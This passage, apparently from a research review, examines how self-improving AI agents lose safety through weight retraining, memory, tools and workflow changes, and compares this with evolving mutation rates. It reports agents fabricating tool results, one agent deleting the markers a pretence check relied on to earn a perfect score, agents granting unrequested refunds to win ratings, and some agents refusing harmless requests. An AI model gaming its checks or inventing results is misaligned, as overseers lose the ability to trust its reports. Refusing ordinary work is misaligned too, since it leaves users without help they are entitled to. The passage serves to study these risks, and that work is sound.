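All of these measures can change while an agent's values stay the same. An agent that is willing to write malware but programs badly will look fairly safe, then more dangerous once its programming improves.

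Refusals are also hard to measure. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 32 requests, the model was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. Tests that search for refusal phrases can also miss changes. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used such a test on a model's answers to 658 reworded prompts and found no refusals, although the rewording had made a standard refusal sentence more likely in 99.7% of cases.

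A change in values should last and affect behaviour in many situations. A lower refusal rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of such a change, and similar shifts on several unrelated tests are stronger evidence.

### Four ways of becoming less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for harmful side effects of an agent's attempts to improve itself. They tested agents that retrained their weights, added to their memory, made new tools or changed their workflow, the sequence of steps they follow in a task.

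| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Malware requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Malware requests refused | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, four Qwen2.5 models | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64–71% | 57–64% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
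| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Eight models | Unsafe tool creation or reuse | No baseline | 65.5% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding puzzles, solves them and updates its weights based on the results, with no training data from people. All four models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and on two similar tests. When they retrained two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

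The training data that the models generated contained nothing openly harmful. Practice on harmless puzzles was enough to lower the scores. Shao and colleagues suggest that developers usually add safety training late, so its effects are shallow and further training easily erodes them.

Some of the decline may reflect greater skill at carrying out harmful requests. The malware results are harder to explain by skill, because they measure refusals instead of successful attacks. Two of the four models were also "base" models, which developers had not yet trained to act as assistants, so they had less trained caution to lose.

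SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising on tasks of increasing difficulty. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions that it had previously refused. It completed unsafe actions in 71% of phishing-website tests, up from 18%, but in 13% of tests involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots, down from 44%. The 140 test cases were spread over ten categories, so each percentage is based on few examples.

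SE-Agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and saved in memory the strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, the model refused about half of the malware requests instead of nearly all of them. The share of requests that led to a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the model neither refused nor succeeded.

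In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 memories by hand for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each memory recorded which actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models given these memories chose actions that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories. One customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested.

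These results show how models respond to misleading memories, but not how often agents acquire them. A 100-round simulation gives some evidence that agents can acquire such memories. An agent's behaviour was stable until it gave a customer an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply.

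Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that called for a new tool, then a similar task with a security risk. The agents handled the second task unsafely about two-thirds of the time. Sometimes the tool had a flaw, and sometimes the agent failed to check whether using it was safe. There is no earlier score for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents became less safe. Many of the failures also look like the result of poor security skills rather than a change in values.

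AFlow searches for better ways to organise calls to a model whose weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds and kept the workflow that scored best on HumanEval, a programming test. That workflow asked the model for three solutions, then had the model combine them or choose one. The last step tended to favour detailed answers, including more complete malware.

A simple calculation shows how such a workflow could remove refusals without making the model any more willing to help. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system preferred any answer to a refusal, the chance of refusing would be

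0.363³ ≈ 4.8%.

Shao and colleagues measured 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are not fully independent, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, an agent can refuse less often even if the model inside it has not changed.

### Did the same agents become more capable?

The workflow experiment selected explicitly for programming ability, but Shao and colleagues' safety comparisons do not show how much capability each agent gained. For *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and capability in the same agents. They built a simulated personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendars, health records and finances. The assistant could revise its instructions, memory or tools as it worked. They then stopped the revisions and compared the assistant with a copy that had never revised itself.

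The assistant received feedback on whether it had completed its tasks, but not on its safety scores. This is like a developer choosing agents by their task results without testing their values.

Across three models and 720 tests, self-revision raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The revised agents failed the safety check in 43.9% of the tests, and the unrevised agents never failed it. In one case, an agent rewrote a tool to remove private details only on request instead of by default.

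Those figures greatly overstate the usual difference, because Das and colleagues were deliberately searching for cases in which only the revised agent failed. Across all the tests that the search tried, the revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the unrevised agents. In 514 tests only the revised agent failed, and in 242 only the unrevised one did. Self-revision therefore made behaviour worse on average but also prevented many failures. The search had adjusted even these tests to expose failures, so the counts do not estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

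Rewrites did not always raise capability. When Kimi K2.5 revised its tools, it completed 12.5 percentage points fewer tasks, because the new tools worked poorly outside the tasks it had made them for. It also had safety failures that the unrevised copy did not. Selection for task results would tend to remove an agent that became less capable, along with its unsafe habits.

### Do harmless tasks produce harmful habits?

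In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar effects with memories from harmless tasks. They tested seven models on two sets of web tasks and one set of household tasks. In all 21 comparisons, adding the memories made the agents carry out more harmful requests. On one web test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

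When Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their original values, so longer prompts alone did not explain the increase. Their explanation is that memories of successful work teach an agent how to act but not when to refuse. For example, "Open the cupboard, then put the object inside" is usually harmless advice, but it can be harmful if someone wants to hide something dangerous there.

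Zhao and colleagues also examined the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, came mainly from better formatting. The memory had shown the agent how to write commands that the system would accept, so the agent could complete a task it had previously failed. The test counts this gain in capability as a loss of safety.

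The direction of the change depends on what agents remember. When the agents also encountered harmful tasks and stored examples of refusing them, their safety declined less, but they also began to refuse some harmless requests.

An unsafe habit must also pass to later versions of an agent. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that save useful procedures as written "skills". They erased everything else between tasks, so any lasting change had to come through the skills. They ran each of 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating skills through a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks.

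Performance on harmless tasks rose in 15 of the 21 combinations, and the agents did more harm on the harmful tasks in 17. The agents saved unsafe skills in all 21, but they later caused harm during new, harmless tasks in only 15. Mao and colleagues planted the harmful tasks, so their experiment shows that agents can inherit unsafe habits, but it doesn't show that harmless work produces them.

### A refusal lost everywhere at once

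In one of Irregular's demonstrations, when a coding agent retrained the shared model, the model lost a refusal it had learned. The loss affected every service and coding agent that used the model.

Deleting a bad memory or skill can undo some of the changes described above, but this change was in the weights. The agent had also chosen its own training data. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying it may each be legitimate engineering steps but can together cause lasting changes that nobody separately approved.

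The demonstration shows that this kind of loss can happen, but not how often. The loss also spread through the shared weights, without any selection between agents.

### An agent that defeated its own test

One rewrite in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised a score in the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt was very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. They ran the system separately to evolve agents that did this less often.

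To detect pretence, they had the software add special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. An agent earned the first point if no pretence was detected, and could then earn the second by using tools in every call to the model.

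One agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the record, despite instructions not to change them, so the check had nothing to detect. The model could still invent tool results. Another agent reached 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting invented results from its output.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents because gaming was more common when agents could see it. The rewrite may not have been a deliberate attempt to cheat, since its comments describe a switch to a more structured record. But agents are selected by score regardless of intent, so a perfect score would make this agent more likely to become a parent.

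In the main programming runs, Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents' performance and code changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Rewriting for capability therefore does not always visibly change what agents are willing to do, though this kind of monitoring could have missed small changes in refusals.

### Which value changes could hitchhike?

Suppose that a lineage acquires a capability gain that raises its test score by *b*, along with a value change that by itself alters the score by *v*. If the two effects simply add up, the lineage's score changes by *b* + *v*. There are then three ways in which the value change could spread:

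- **Directly selected** (*v* > 0). The value change raises the score, so selection favours it even without the capability gain.
- **Passenger** (*v* = 0). The value change has no effect on the score and spreads only because it occurs in the same lineage as the gain.
- **Tolerated** (*v* < 0, but *b* + *v* > 0). The value change lowers the score, but the gain more than makes up for it.

For example, a value change that lowers a lineage's score by 3 points could spread along with a capability gain that raises it by 10, because the lineage would still be 7 points ahead. The hitchhiking argument depends on the value changes being either passengers or tolerated.

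| Result | Most likely pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: removal of the markers | Directly selected | The removal itself produced the perfect score |
| Shao and colleagues: unrequested refunds | Directly selected | Refunds earned high ratings |
| Shao and colleagues: fewer refusals after coding puzzles | Passenger | The puzzles did not reward or punish refusals |
| Irregular: the lost refusal | Passenger | The maintenance task did not call for it |
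| Zhao and colleagues: refusal of harmless requests | Tolerated, if a larger gain came with it | Refusing useful work lowers a task score |

The two passenger cases are inferences, because neither experiment measured how the lost refusals affected task scores. The evidence for the tolerated case is weaker still, because Zhao and colleagues did not select agents by score and so did not test whether excessive caution could spread alongside a capability gain.

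Some of the results do not fit a model with two separate changes. Asking for several answers, as AFlow does, may both improve its programming and reduce its refusals. Memories that make an agent more inclined to act could likewise help it finish both harmless and harmful tasks. Biologists call a mutation that affects several traits pleiotropic. Selection for one effect brings the others along, and recombination cannot separate them. Much of the evidence for misevolution could also come from single changes with several effects, in which case the comparison with a hitchhiking mutation is only partly right.

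To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could copy the method biologists used to show that a *mutH* mutation had hitchhiked. They would compare the original agent with versions that had only the capability gain, only the value change, or both. If nobody could build a version with the gain alone, the two effects might come from a single change. Das and colleagues attribute the failures they observed to self-revision as a whole, and note that tracing a failure to a particular update would require an agent that differs only in that update.

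Gaming a test is directly selected, but it can also help a tendency to self-modify spread. Suppose agents that often rewrite themselves are the first to find a way to fool a test. Developers who trust the score will copy them, and the copies will inherit the tendency, which would have hitchhiked on a false improvement. This is an inference, not an observed result.

It is also unclear whether value changes increase in proportion to the number of rewrites. The invented example with ready and careful agents assumed that a fixed 1% of working rewrites altered an agent's values. The gradual decline in Absolute Zero is roughly consistent with a steady rate. In Zhao and colleagues' memory experiments, however, unsafe behaviour rose quickly at first and then levelled off in most runs, and in Shao and colleagues' memory simulation a single refund seems to have triggered the change. If most value changes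 come early, a careful agent could eventually have nearly as many of them as a ready one.

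## What happens when evolving programs can alter their own mutation rate?

In most of the agent systems described so far, people or an outer program decide how often agents rewrite themselves, so a tendency to rewrite more or less often has little chance to spread. Researchers who evolve simpler programs have long let each program inherit its own mutation rate. Their experiments come closest to directly testing whether a tendency to change can spread along with the improvements it produces.

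### Solutions that inherit their own mutation size

An evolution strategy searches for good numerical settings, such as the dimensions of a machine part. It makes slightly altered copies of its candidate solutions, scores the copies and keeps the best. In a self-adaptive version, each solution also carries a mutation size, σ, which sets how much its copies tend to differ from it.

*Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024) gives the standard update rule. A parent with settings *x* and mutation size σ produces a child in two steps:

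σ′ = σ × e^(τ*z*)

*x*′ = *x* + σ′ × *z*′

Both *z* and *z*′ are random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The parameter τ controls how quickly mutation sizes can change. If τ is 0.3, a child's mutation size is usually between 0.74 and 1.35 times its parent's.

The child uses its new mutation size immediately, so a child that scores well carries the size that helped to produce it. Selection acts on the mutation size indirectly, because the score depends only on the settings. If a solution is 10 units from the best value, a child that moves 2 units toward it beats one that moves half a unit, so large sizes tend to spread. When the solution is only half a unit away, a 2-unit step overshoots but a half-unit step can land exactly on the best value, so small sizes take over.

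This is deliberate hitchhiking, but selection acts sooner than in bacteria because a mutation size affects the child's own score, whereas a mutator allele mostly benefits only when some later descendant gets a helpful mutation. The rule also raises the average mutation size without any selection, by about 4.6% per generation when τ is 0.3, so a rising average alone doesn't show that selection favoured larger mutations.

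*Neutrality* describes a fuller version where solutions also inherit the directions in which their copies tend to vary. A lineage can then change some settings a lot while leaving others nearly fixed.

Inherited mutation rates can determine whether a population solves a problem. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) constructs a problem that needs a high rate in one region and a low rate in another. Populations with inherited rates solve it efficiently. Those that always use the low rate get stuck, and those that always use the high rate, or choose between the two at random, can take exponentially long.

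### When mutation sizes shrink too early

Self-adaptation often fails because mutation sizes shrink towards zero while better solutions are still available. Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection*, call this the vanishing mutation rate problem. Most mutations lower the score, so a good solution's copies are most likely to score well if they barely differ from it.

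Kumar and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether selection acts on the average result of a mutation size or on its best result. Very small mutations help about as often as they harm, so their average effect is close to zero. Large mutations usually make a good solution worse. The mutation size with the best average result is therefore often zero. But if a solution has ten slightly mutated copies, the best of the ten will typically improve by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the changes. When selection acts on that best copy, larger mutations are better until they become too disruptive.

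Kumar and colleagues' remedy assigns each mutation size to a group of solutions and selects sizes by the best improvement in each group. On a range of standard test problems, the selected sizes closely matched the best long-term sizes, which they estimated by repeatedly running the search ahead. Performance fell when they selected by the average improvement instead. Ordinary self-adaptation worked well only on fairly smooth problems, where small steps lead steadily towards better solutions.

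Developers of AI agents face a similar choice. Keeping only the best of many rewrites would tend to favour bold rewriting, while judging agents by their typical rewrite would favour caution. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Kumar and colleagues did not study such agents.

### Digital organisms that evolve too little mutation

Clune, Misevic and colleagues studied the same problem in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), using Avida, a virtual world of small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Programs that evolve the ability to perform logic operations replicate faster. Each population contained 3,600 programs with genomes of 100 instructions, and evolved for about 15,000 generations.

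When the mutation rate was fixed, populations adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation, a rate at which only about 1% of offspring are exact copies. When the rate could evolve, it ended far below this optimum, whether it started above or below. Populations that started above the optimum passed through it on the way down.

In the long run, the programs gained much less fitness when their mutation rates could evolve. At the best fixed rate, a typical population ended up about 280 trillion times as fit as its ancestor. Populations with evolving rates typically became about 40,000 times as fit if they started with a high rate, and 17 times as fit if they started with a low one.

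Low mutation rates won because their benefits came sooner. Clune and colleagues had programs with the mutation rate that was best in the long term compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations.

Clune and colleagues suspected that the cause was fitness valleys, in which a program has to get worse before it can get better. They tested this by varying the width of the valley in much simpler programs. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved a mutation rate close to the best one. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, because helpful mutations took longer to arrive.

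Lineages with the best mutation rate took over the population in 149 of 250 contests against rivals that mutated a quarter as often. When one member of the best-rate lineage started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for a crossing, that lineage took over in 242 contests. As with bacterial mutators, a high rate did well if a gain came soon enough.

AI agents may face valleys too, as the two score-lowering steps on the way to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent suggest.

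### Networks that make their own mutations

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes 1,000 neural networks that each learned both to classify handwritten digits and to copy their own genome, a string of 100 zeros and ones. A network's copying mistakes became mutations in its offspring, whereas in Avida the experimenters decide how mutations arise.

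The networks also inherited a setting that divided their training between copying and classification. More weight on copying could make mutations rarer, while more weight on classification could increase the number of offspring. The mutation rate evolved over 6,000 generations, but because the setting directly affected both tasks, a change in the rate would not by itself be evidence of hitchhiking.

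In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2025) tested networks that generate random changes to copies of themselves and inherit the settings that scale those changes. In one task, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers swapped the left and right controls at generation 600 and swapped them back at generation 1,000. In all ten runs, the best networks returned to a perfect score after both swaps. None of the other methods tested, including ordinary self-adaptation and the method of Kumar and colleagues, did so consistently.

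Differences between the networks grew soon after each swap. In a walking task, they shrank sharply after a breakthrough. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as evolved control of mutation, with exploration when the task changes and then fine adjustments around a good solution. However, the distances they measured between networks also shrink when one lineage takes over, so distances alone do not show how much of the change came from the mutation settings.

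The design also made it hard for mutation to stop. Every copy received a little extra noise, even if its inherited mutation settings were zero, so a lineage could always evolve a higher rate again.

### Prompts that carry their own editing instructions

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, was an early version of this idea for language models. It evolved prompts for answering questions. Each member of a population of 50 had two task prompts, with instructions for answering, and a mutation prompt, with instructions for rewriting the task prompts, which might be to put them in different words.

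In each contest, the system compared two members on a sample of 100 questions, then replaced the loser with an altered copy of the winner. The score depended only on the task prompts, so a mutation prompt could spread by staying with the successful task prompts it had helped to write. The system sometimes altered the mutation prompts too, so the method of rewriting could evolve.

This is close to hitchhiking, except that a way of rewriting could spread, rather than a higher rate of rewriting. For each copy, the system chose one of nine kinds of change with equal probability. It also gave each copy a 10% chance of receiving a task prompt from another member of the population. This recombination separates a mutation prompt from the task prompts it produced.

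After 20 to 30 generations, the evolved prompts usually beat standard ones. On a test of school mathematics, the best scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for a rival method of prompt optimisation. Removing any of the parts that let the system revise its own methods usually lowered the scores, but these comparisons don't show how much of those parts' benefit came from mutation prompts spreading with good task prompts.

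### Language models that copy themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) comes closest to addressing what happens when language models control their own copying. In its first experiment, the genome is a string of text that the computer runs as a program. The program builds a new language model and trains it on the same string. The new model then writes out the genome from memory, and any mistakes it makes are mutations in its offspring.

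Hintze held the randomness of the models' text generation constant, so a model's mutation rate depended on how well it had memorised its genome. In the first lineage, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because nearly the whole genome was code and almost any mistake broke it.

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze built a deliberately poor copier with about 27,000 weights. Its copy fidelity was 5.5% at the start. Its genome contained 48 lines that adjusted the network's size and training. A mistake in one of these lines could make copying slightly better or worse without breaking the program.

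A population of 100 models then competed for 16 generations. Each model received the same computing budget and used what remained after training to produce offspring. Hintze drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, including those that did not work. Models that copied themselves accurately therefore had more working descendants.

The population nearly died out at first, with only 7 to 12 of its 100 members working in generations 1 to 3. By the end, copy fidelity had reached 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every working model in the last generation had inherited both.

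| Model | Main change | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | None | 2 of 24 |
| After the first mutation | Slightly wider network | 12 of 21 |
| After the second mutation | Learning rate 2.5 times as high | 21 of 25 |

Selection here directly favored accurate copying. The models had no other task, so a high mutation rate could offer little benefit beyond better or more efficient ways to copy. The result also comes from only one population, though the large rise in fidelity and the two traceable mutations make chance an unlikely explanation.

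An earlier run by Hintze, which used a different rule for choosing parents, had the opposite effect. The rule favoured models that needed little training, regardless of how many working offspring they produced. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

### When mutation switched itself off

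In another experiment, the weights were the genome. Each model wrote a short program that copied its weights and randomly changed a few. The program also contained a controller, a table of moves for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Each extra success in 80 trials raised a model's expected number of offspring by 20%.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one of a model's 10,761 weights changed in each child. Most of these populations died out because mutations that broke the copying program built up faster than selection could remove them. Across all four rates, the working models improved only from 50% correct to an average of 57 to 60%.

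Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived by turning mutation off. Their programs were written in Python, where a # sign makes the computer ignore the rest of a line. A change in the weights led the models to write this sign in the middle of the line that mutated the weights. The program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. This happened independently in all twelve populations.

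A model that stops mutating can spread because fewer of its children fail. If new mutations cause 30% of children to fail, stopping mutation leaves 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many working children. Two extra successes in the game give almost the same advantage, since each multiplies the number of children by 1.2 and 1.2² = 1.44. But better play may require several lucky changes, while stopping mutation takes only one and works immediately.

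Hintze then tried to prevent this by not letting exact copies of their parents reproduce. All 80 populations in that test died out, either because harmful mutations built up or because too few children differed from their parents.

Stopping mutation is also dangerous when survival depends on learning something new. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that had to find food and water. Every agent in a population had the same mutation size, which could not evolve. Populations died out when mutation size was very small or very large.

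### A mutator confined to one part of the genome

Hintze had more success with a lineage that mutated mainly where change could help. It again used the text genome, with a 64-letter controller for the same block-catching game. Each letter set the player's response to one situation.

The program trained the new model on eight versions of the genome that were identical except in the controller, where about one in sixteen letters was replaced at random. The model therefore learned to copy most of the genome accurately but to vary the controller, and its offspring typically differed from it in about four of the controller's 64 letters. On average, 16 of every 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside the controller.

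At each step, Hintze sampled 20 offspring and continued with the best player that could reproduce. A random controller handles about 47% of trials correctly, and the best controller without memory handles 77.5%. The lineage passed 77.5% within 8 steps and played perfectly at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. The lineage improved about as fast as a conventional program that mutated the controller directly.

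This was not a full mutator by the definition used for bacteria, because it raised the mutation rate in only part of the genome. Some disease-causing bacteria have comparable stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often. This lineage avoided most of the harm from mutation while still producing plenty of useful changes. For the same reason, engineers might let an agent rewrite only part of itself.

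Hintze built the mutator into the ancestor and followed one lineage, with no rival that mutated less, so the experiment did not show that such a mutator would spread by hitchhiking. Hintze expects that a lineage without it would have adapted much more slowly, but did not run that comparison.

### What changed without selection

Two other lineages carried material that did not count towards their success. One carried a shortened version of a short story by Ambrose Bierce, and the other carried 100 facts written as questions and answers. Hintze selected both for accurate and efficient copying and followed them for 300 steps.

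| Lineage | What selection rewarded | What improved | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Accurate, cheap copying | Cost fell more than 20,000-fold | The story lost its title, many words and some of its meaning |
| Facts | Accurate, cheap copying | Nothing | 26 of the 100 fact lines mutated |
| Controller | Success in the game | The lineage played perfectly | Copying cost doubled, and the mutator was damaged |

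The model with the facts could answer 84 of the 100 questions at the end, down from all 100 at the start. This lineage found no helpful mutation, so the changes to its facts could not have hitchhiked on one. They built up because selection did not remove them. An agent's values could likewise change in a lineage that never became more capable, if those values had no effect on its test results.

Selection may have helped to shorten the story. Two deletions cut it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, and a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy. This is direct selection for losing material, and it would not apply to every change in the story's wording.

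The controller lineage damaged the machinery that had helped it adapt. At step 2, a mutation interfered with the rule for ending training and doubled the resources needed for copying. At step 97, another mutation left the mutator unable to write three of the controller's twelve possible letters. The lineage still reached a perfect score ten steps later, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the process that produced it is intact.

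### Why did exact copying win?

Mutation did far more harm in Hintze's programs than it usually does in bacteria. The microbial mutator of Raynes and colleagues had a mutational load (the fitness lost to harmful mutations) of about 1% per generation, whereas Hintze's poor copier made an error in almost 95% of its offspring. When the weights were the genome, the copying code took up 70% of the text the models produced, so most changes to that text affected the copying code.

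The populations were also small, and their slow progress in the game suggests that helpful mutations were rare. The formula of Raynes and colleagues gives a rough threshold for when selection would favour a mutator. In a population of 100, with each helpful mutation raising the number of offspring by 20%, there would have to be at least one helpful mutation for every 31 harmful ones. Hintze did not measure this ratio, and the formula assumes a lighter load than many of these populations carried.

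Random damage also affects the mutation rate differently in bacteria and in evolving programs. Bacteria need working repair genes to copy their DNA accurately, so breaking one of those genes raises the rate. The twelve program populations that stopped mutating had needed a working line of code to mutate, so breaking that line lowered their rate to zero. AI agents resemble these programs in that computers copy files exactly unless something changes them, and an agent needs working tools and instructions to rewrite itself. Accidental damage might therefore be more likely to stop an agent from rewriting itself than to make it do so more often, though nobody has measured this.

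### How far do such small models speak for large agents?

Hintze's evolving models had about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, and their mutations were blind copying errors. Large agents can read their code, choose a change and test it. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs produced an estimated fewer than three bad rewrites for every good one, compared with 31 in the calculation above. Testing would also remove many broken agents before anyone copied them. The great harm from mutation in Hintze's experiments is thus a poor guide to the harm from self-rewriting in capable agents.

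Hintze also tested whether a real language model could reproduce by teaching. The parent, a small model called Qwen3-0.6B with about 600 million weights, generated text to train a new network that started with random weights. After training on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the child could copy the genome almost exactly, but on standard tests it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing.

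Training one such child took about two days on a powerful rented processor. Hintze estimates that training 100 better ones, each on 10 billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. The parent also needed special training to produce the genome, because it was too small to write one otherwise. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion weights.

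Large agents are more likely to copy their weights exactly and then change them by further training, as the agent in Irregular's experiment did. Hintze discusses but does not test lineages that copy their weights and retrain on inherited, changing data. In such a lineage, changes to the agents' knowledge or values would come from retraining rather than copying. How fast these changes built up would depend on how often the agents retrained and how much each round changed beyond its target.

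## Do lineages that keep rewriting themselves outlast those that stop?

In Hintze's experiments, some programs survived by switching off their own mutation, because further change did them little good and a lot of damage. Capable agents may have much more to gain from rewriting themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides a way to calculate and compare how fast lineages that keep changing and lineages that stop grow over many generations.

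### A tree of programs

Mutations in DNA are usually small, random and roughly reversible. An AI that designs its own successor could produce one quite unlike itself, and its descendants would almost never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an infinite branching tree, in which each program leads only to new ones.

Two quantities determine how a population spreads along the tree:

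- *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n* as its successor. It depends on the code of *m*, so people do not control it.
- *f*ₘ is the fitness of program *m*, which is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants.

If *y*ₘ is the current amount of program *m*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is the sum over all parents of

*Q*ₙₘ × *f*ₘ × *y*ₘ.

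Suppose that 100 copies of program A have a fitness of 1.2 and design program B 75% of the time and program C 25% of the time. The next generation contains 90 copies of B and 30 of C. If B has a fitness of 0.5 and C has a fitness of 2, B leaves 45 descendants and C leaves 60, so C's lineage is already larger.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. Ronald Fisher proved that selection never lowers a population's average fitness if there is no mutation, but here every new design can be a large mutation. If each program designed only one successor, and each successor was worse than the last, selection would have no alternatives to act on and fitness would keep falling.

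### How fast a whole lineage grows

A program's own fitness does not show how well its descendants will do. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run. If one unit of program *n* has *Z*(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that

*Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* increases.

A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 0.8 and 1.5 grows by a factor of 1.2 every two generations, so its exponent is √1.2, or about 1.095 per generation. It eventually overtakes a lineage with a steady fitness of 1.05, even though it shrinks every other generation. Some lineages never approach a single long-run rate, and for these Harris uses the upper and lower limits of the rate.

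Harris proves that if the lower limit of a group of programs' growth exponent is greater than the upper limit for all other programs, the group's share of the population approaches 100%, however small it was at the start. When two lineages have equal exponents, smaller differences decide the outcome, and one of them may still die out.

A descendant's exponent also cannot exceed its ancestor's. The ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's entire lineage, so it grows at least as fast in the long run. A descendant can be much fitter than its ancestor, but the ancestor's exponent already accounts for the possibility of producing that descendant. A rewrite can therefore preserve or reduce a lineage's long-run growth rate, but not increase it.

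Developers already use a rough substitute for this measure when they choose agents by their descendants' results, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), that system draws a plausible success rate at random for each family of agents, based on the family's record so far. This gives families with few test results a chance to be tested further. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that an agent can inherit better task skills without becoming better at making improvements.

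### What copying guarantees

Harris considers two conditions that prevent a lineage from losing the improvements it finds. Both use a number η (eta) between 0 and 1.

Under η-preservation, at least a fraction η of every program's offspring are as fit as their parent or fitter. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its successor. Under η-locking, every program has at least an η chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only produce more locked copies.

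With η-preservation, a program of fitness *f* has at least η × *f* offspring that are as fit as it is, and the same applies to those offspring. If *f*\* is the best fitness that the lineage can reach, its exponent is therefore at least

η × *f*\*.

Suppose a lineage that keeps rewriting itself competes with one that never changes and has a fitness of 1. The self-rewriting lineage can reach a fitness of at most 1.3.

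| η | Guaranteed exponent with η-preservation | Exponent with η-locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 | 1.3 |

With η-preservation at 0.9, the changing lineage is certain to take over, because 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, which is greater than 1. At 0.6, the bound doesn't guarantee either outcome. The lineage would lose if the other 40% of its offspring were useless, but it could still win if they were only slightly less fit than their parents. The bound guarantees a takeover when η exceeds 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

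Judging by its logs, about 28% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewriting attempts seem to have improved the agent. With η at 0.28, the bound would guarantee a takeover only if the best reachable agent were more than 3.6 times as fit as the frozen one. Developers can raise η by keeping the previous version whenever a rewrite fails. But the condition must hold for every program in the lineage, so an average from one system's logs cannot show that the condition is met.

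Even when η-preservation guarantees a takeover, the population's average fitness can keep rising and falling. η-locking has a stronger effect. A locked copy has no failed offspring, so its exponent equals its fitness, no matter how small η is. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, almost the entire population eventually consists of locked programs whose fitness is close to the best reachable value.

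Without an upper limit, a new program can be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all the older locked copies. If most of those offspring are useless, a large part of the population is useless too, and this can happen repeatedly.

### Exploring first and locking later

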